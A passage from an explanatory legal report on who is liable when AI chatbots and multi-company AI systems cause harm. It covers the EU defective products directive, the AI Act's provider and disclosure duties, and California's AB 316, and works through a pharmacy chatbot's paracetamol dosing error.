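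In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations work under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. Only in the first can an organisation collect a complete log without the others' agreement. In the second, the organisations could write logging duties into their shared rules. On the open internet, an operator may not know whom to ask for logs.

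Even complete logs may not isolate the cause if components change each other's effects. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* compares some AI supply chains to a blended soup, from which nobody can remove one ingredient to find out what tastes wrong. In its example, an employee having a moment of stress writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's classifier then identifies a crisis, a model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employer ends up with a formal report. Testers who checked only the model would find nothing wrong with its reply, and those who checked the whole product would see the report but not what caused it.

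The paper therefore proposes that auditors follow requests through the components and establish which company controls each one and how it changes what the next one receives. For the airline, this would mean testing the search component and the model together on an expired page before a customer encountered one. Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work, because six components with two versions each can be combined in 64 ways. But six components form only 15 pairs, and an auditor could start with the pairs whose makers have never tested them together.

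## European and Californian statutes that assign responsibility in advance

In most of the earlier cases, a court or regulator had to decide who was responsible after something had gone wrong, often under laws that predate chatbots. The EU and California have since passed laws that settle some of these questions in advance. A new EU directive makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective software, even if they were careful. The EU's AI Act gives the companies behind an AI system duties to carry out before anyone complains. California's AB 316 is much shorter and removes one defence.

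### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't make clear whether software was a product. The new directive covers paid and free software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, which was the least convincing step in *Moffatt*.

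The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, reject two excuses that companies have made for their AI. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If Matthias's adaptive lift injured someone through such behaviour, its maker would remain liable under this rule.

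Chatbots may still fall outside the new directive, because its recitals also state that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper's home-remedy column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

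A chatbot is software, but it gives the user information, so a company could compare its chatbot's answer to the horseradish column. The injured person could reply that nobody at the company wrote the answer, and that the defect is in the software that composed it. The reply seems stronger, since the directive covers damage that software causes by running. But it is untested, and a claimant would be safer arguing that the chatbot's design is defective than that one of its sentences is. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*.

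### Who has to pay

A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. An operator that hires a vendor to build a chatbot and adds its own logo is therefore a manufacturer. It is also liable for defects in the components if it integrated them or agreed to their integration. The injured person can sue the operator without finding out which component failed.

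The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. Components include digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, so the definition could cover a model or search index that runs on another company's computers. A component maker can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. In that respect, the directive protects suppliers more than the Florida rule in *Garcia*, under which the maker of a non-defective component can be liable.

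Companies normally escape liability if they can prove that the defect probably arose after they released the product. That defence doesn't work for software that remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes any product the manufacturer can still update. A supplier that replaces its hosted model therefore can't escape liability for a defect in the new version by showing that the earlier version was safe.

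A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law has no test of its own for a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. The upgrade that let Tessa generate its own replies would probably have met both conditions if it had happened in the EU under these rules, but Cass ran the service it changed, so it would have been liable as the original manufacturer. A company that downloads a model and retrains it to give medical advice is a better example of a new manufacturer. Such a company can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part that its changes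 did not affect.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can try to recover part of that amount from the others under national law. Neither contracts nor national caps can limit what a company owes the injured person. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable.

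### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. For a response stack, proving these could be impossible without the companies' records. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.

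If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

Another presumption applies when complex technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage, or both. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and add that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. If an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a chatbot's design was defective, that might not be enough in a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, but it could be enough for the presumption.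 The defendant can still rebut the presumption.

The disclosure rule covers only the parties to the case. The directive leaves national law to decide whether a court can order a third party to hand over evidence. When several companies supply parts of a system, a claimant may therefore have to sue a supplier to see its logs. Claimants normally have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

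Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. This would rarely help a company whose chatbot invented a fact or misread a source, since AI companies know that this happens. It would be more likely to help with a new kind of failure that no researcher had described.

### Harms the directive leaves out

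Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Someone who suffers one of these harms can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages.

The recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damaged property), invasions of privacy and discrimination, and damage to reputation is not among the harms the directive lists as covered. The directive would therefore not cover Jake Moffatt's fare or the damage to the reputations of the Munich publishers and the BBC. A programmer who got an older model than the one they had chosen would also have no claim. A family like the Raines could in principle use the directive, since their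 claim concerns a death, and so could someone whose eating disorder returned after a chatbot's diet advice.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. The directive would not change that, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Customers would have to rely on contract law or prove that the company was at fault.

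The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Parliament's centrist groups disagreed in October 2026 about whether to try again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member who supported liability rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a good argument for the directive that already exists, but it is less help to someone whose AI agent has bought the wrong shares, because that loss involves no physical damage.

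### Which countries were ready

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted their progress with less than four months to go:

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
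| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Of the countries with draft laws, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were furthest ahead and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. An injured person in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't create a disclosure rule that the country never passed.

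National laws will also differ, although the directive generally forbids stricter or weaker versions. Finland will use an option in the directive to stop manufacturers from arguing that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make it easier to use the presumption that applies when proof is difficult, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

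A chatbot or other product that reached the market before 9 December stays under the 1985 rules. But if a software update or an AI system's continued learning substantially changes the product, the modified version counts as a new product from that moment. Operators update chatbots often, so many old ones may come under the new rules without anyone noticing when.

### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

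The AI Act sets duties for companies, and authorities enforce it with fines. It does not give an injured person a right to compensation. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation or person who uses an AI system professionally. The pharmacy had its chat assistant developed and offers it under its own name, so it is probably both provider and deployer. The model supplier is the provider of a general-purpose model, which is subject to separate rules.

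The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or work as safety components in certain regulated products. For these systems, Article 25 can move the provider's duties from one company to another. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
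- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then loses that role for that system but must help the new provider. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specified that the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many model suppliers will have good reason to include that statement in their standard terms.

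Companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give the system's provider. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), this is meant to let the provider comply with its own duties. The Omnibus made breaches of either duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The written agreement is a legal answer to Cobbe's accountability horizon, since a supplier can no longer withhold what it knows about failures. But the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has postponed it.

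Article 53, which is already in force, places a broader duty on suppliers of general-purpose models. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can do and where they are unreliable. The pharmacy's software firm could learn from this documentation that a model tends to answer when it should ask a question. The documentation goes to companies, so Article 53 gives the parent nothing.

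The Omnibus also makes providers directly responsible for preventing one kind of output. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system that can readily produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse images, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals list filters among the possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to produce such images. No such rule was in force when X blamed users for Grok's images, but under the ban a provider can't defend a missing safeguard by pointing to what users typed.

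Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise most systems whose maker also supplied the general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can order a company to explain its system and keep relevant records. A national authority would supervise the pharmacy's chat assistant, because someone else supplied the model.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
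|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
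| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including Article 25 | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the last two dates arrive generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

### What users have a right to know

Article 50 contains the Act's main disclosure duties. DLA Piper (2026) counts four, two for providers and two for deployers. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

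Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system if this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the rules, though they do not bind courts. Reed Smith reads them as interpreting this exception strictly, so providers of general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants should not rely on it. The duty also applies when a person may review the output. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that the provider is responsible for telling people about the AI, though a deployer may have to help make the notice work.

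None of these duties requires a company to tell a user which model answered or that a filter acted. A notice reading "You are chatting with an AI" satisfies the first duty whether the reply came from GPT-4o or a safety model. The machine-readable mark must show that AI made the text, but need not name the model. William Fry notes that the guidelines encourage model suppliers to add marks at the model level, even where Article 50 does not formally apply to them, but the aim is to help other companies comply. ChatGPT's unannounced switches and the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would not have broken Article 50.

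EU consumer law might also help, since it prohibits misleading consumers in ways that affect what they buy. A company that lists one model in a menu and answers with another could be doing this, and the subscribers who chose GPT-4o would have had a plausible complaint. Under the new product liability rules, a court could also order a company to disclose its router and filter logs after an injury, but that is too late to help a user decide whether to trust an answer.

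A duty to name the model would mean little extra work for companies like Anthropic that already do it. Disclosure of filter decisions would be harder to write into law. Filters check nearly every message and usually do nothing, so a rule would have to pick out the cases where a filter changed the answer or which model gave it. Legislators could reasonably exempt details that help people evade a filter.

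### California's AB 316

AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute isn't limited to injuries, so it could apply to a lost refund or a false accusation as well as to an overdose. It would have barred Aesthetify from arguing in a Californian court that its chatbot worked autonomously.

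The law does not affect any other defence. A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault. OpenAI could still make its main arguments in *Raine*, about causation and how Adam used ChatGPT, and NEDA could still have blamed Cass.

If the forbidden argument returns, it will most likely be as a claim about foreseeability. A company barred from pleading that its chatbot acted independently can still plead that no reasonable company would have expected the chatbot's behavior, relying on much the same evidence. But the claimant can then ask what tests the company ran and what earlier complaints it received, questions the company would have avoided by simply calling the system autonomous.

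AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, so claimants must still prove every element of an existing ground, such as negligence or a defective product. Its practical effect may be small, because courts had shown little sympathy for the autonomy defence before the law passed. But it spares claimants from arguing against that defence, which matters most for people without a lawyer, such as Moffatt.

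Utah had adopted a narrower version in 2024. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Another California law, SB 243, has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This comes close to requiring the link between detecting a danger and acting on it that the Raines say was missing. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the pharmacy's bot.

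At the federal level, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer. The act would settle the dispute in *Raine* over whether ChatGPT is a product and bring American law closer to the European directive.

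### The pharmacy's overdose

Suppose the child who received a double dose of paracetamol falls ill and spends several days in hospital. Four companies helped produce the answer. The pharmacy put its name on the app. A software firm built the app's chat assistant and followed the pharmacy's instruction to keep answers short. A drug-information company supplied the leaflets and ran the search that found the wrong one. The model supplier ran the router, the model and the filter.

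Under the European directive, the parent can claim on the child's behalf against any of the four, though not with equal chances:

| Company | Why it might be liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Its name is on the app, and it had the assistant made | The harm came from information, which is not a product |
| Software firm | It built an assistant that did not ask for the strength | The pharmacy's instructions caused the defect |
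| Drug-information company | Its search software returned a leaflet without checking the strength | The leaflet was accurate, and the assistant never sent the strength |
| Model supplier | Its model did not ask, and its filter did not catch the dose | The defect lay in the design of the app |

The pharmacy is the obvious defendant. The parent would argue that people are entitled to expect a pharmacy's assistant to ask which of two strengths is in the bottle before giving a dose in millilitres. The court must take account of foreseeable use, which easily includes parents forgetting to mention the strength. The parent would not have to show which component should have asked.

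The model supplier has a good defence for the model, which copied the figure correctly, and a weaker one for the filter, because the directive requires courts to consider whether a product made to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals compare such products to smoke alarms. But a filter that is given only a normal dose has no sign of danger to detect.

The parent needs the hospital's records, the bottle and preferably a screenshot as evidence. If the screenshot is missing, the court can order the pharmacy to disclose its log of the conversation. The court may not be able to order the drug-information company to disclose its search log unless the parent has sued that company too or national law allows it. Once the parent has proved the defect, the court should presume that it caused any liver damage, because liver damage is a typical result of too much paracetamol.

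The companies will point out that the strength was printed on the bottle. The directive lets a court reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault. Here the injured person is the child, who isn't responsible for a parent, so on a literal reading the parent is a third party whose mistake does not reduce the child's compensation. National courts might resist that reading, since some countries count a parent's carelessness against the child.

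Suppose that the financial losses come to €20,000 and compensation for pain to €30,000, and that all four companies are liable. A court assigns 40% of the final cost to the pharmacy, 30% to the software firm, 20% to the drug-information company and 10% to the model supplier. The parent can still collect all €50,000 from the pharmacy. The pharmacy can then seek the other 60%, or €30,000, from the other three companies, although a cap in one of its vendor contracts may reduce that amount if national law allows.

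In California the parent would probably sue for negligence, and perhaps for a defective product if the court accepted that the assistant was one. AB 316 would stop all four companies from arguing that the AI chose the dose by itself. They could still blame one another, and could also blame the parent for not reading the label. In a negligence case there, each defendant is liable for the whole financial loss but only for its own share of the compensation for pain. With the same sums in dollars and the same shares, the most the parent could collect from the pharmacy would be

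$20,000 + 0.40 × $30,000 = $32,000.

The parent would have to recover the remaining $18,000 from the other three companies, so identifying and suing everyone who contributed matters much more in California.

The AI Act would not entitle the parent to compensation. The pharmacy is probably the provider, so it must make sure that users know the assistant is AI, which it has presumably done. If the assistant's medical purpose made it a medical device that needs outside certification, it would also be a high-risk system. From August 2028, the pharmacy would then need a risk management process, which should reveal that the syrup comes in two strengths. If the pharmacy failed to meet a safety requirement of this kind after that date, the court would presume a defect, which could help the parent.

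### Small firms and open-source developers

Strict liability can be hard on a small operator, such as an independent pharmacy that might have to pay for a defect introduced by a much larger company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects to placing every regulatory duty on one party because that party would be responsible for things outside its knowledge and control. Component makers have the opposite worry, that claimants will pursue them instead of the operator. In January 2026 the Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, pointed to the financial burden that the German bill places on manufacturers, particularly component manufacturers.

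The directive's rationale is that the injured person knows and controls even less than the company held liable. It describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly, and it leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This works if the operator can afford to pay the injured person first and sue the other companies later. A small pharmacy may need insurance to do that, and insurers have been adding exclusions for AI.

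If a software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put its component on the market, its customer can waive the right to recover money from it. The injured person can still sue the firm directly. In the example, if the software firm qualified and the pharmacy had signed such a waiver, the pharmacy could recover €15,000 instead of €30,000 and would bear €35,000 of the €50,000. The waiver protects small developers at the expense of their customers, who may also be small.

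The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to a public repository doesn't normally change that. But if a company integrates the software into a commercial product, that company is liable for its defects. Under the directive, a volunteer who publishes a free search tool owes the child nothing, and a pharmacy that builds the tool into its app cannot recover compensation from the volunteer. The exemption ends if the developer charges for the software or takes personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

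The AI Act's exemptions are narrower. Suppliers of open-source tools and components don't have to sign an agreement to help the provider of a high-risk system, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if their models are open source. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages the exempt suppliers to publish documentation. Open-source models are exempt from some of Article 53's paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that an open-source system is still subject to the Act if it is high-risk or falls under Article 50, as a chatbot does. Small companies mainly get lower maximum fines and simpler forms, and the Omnibus extended both to some medium-sized companies.
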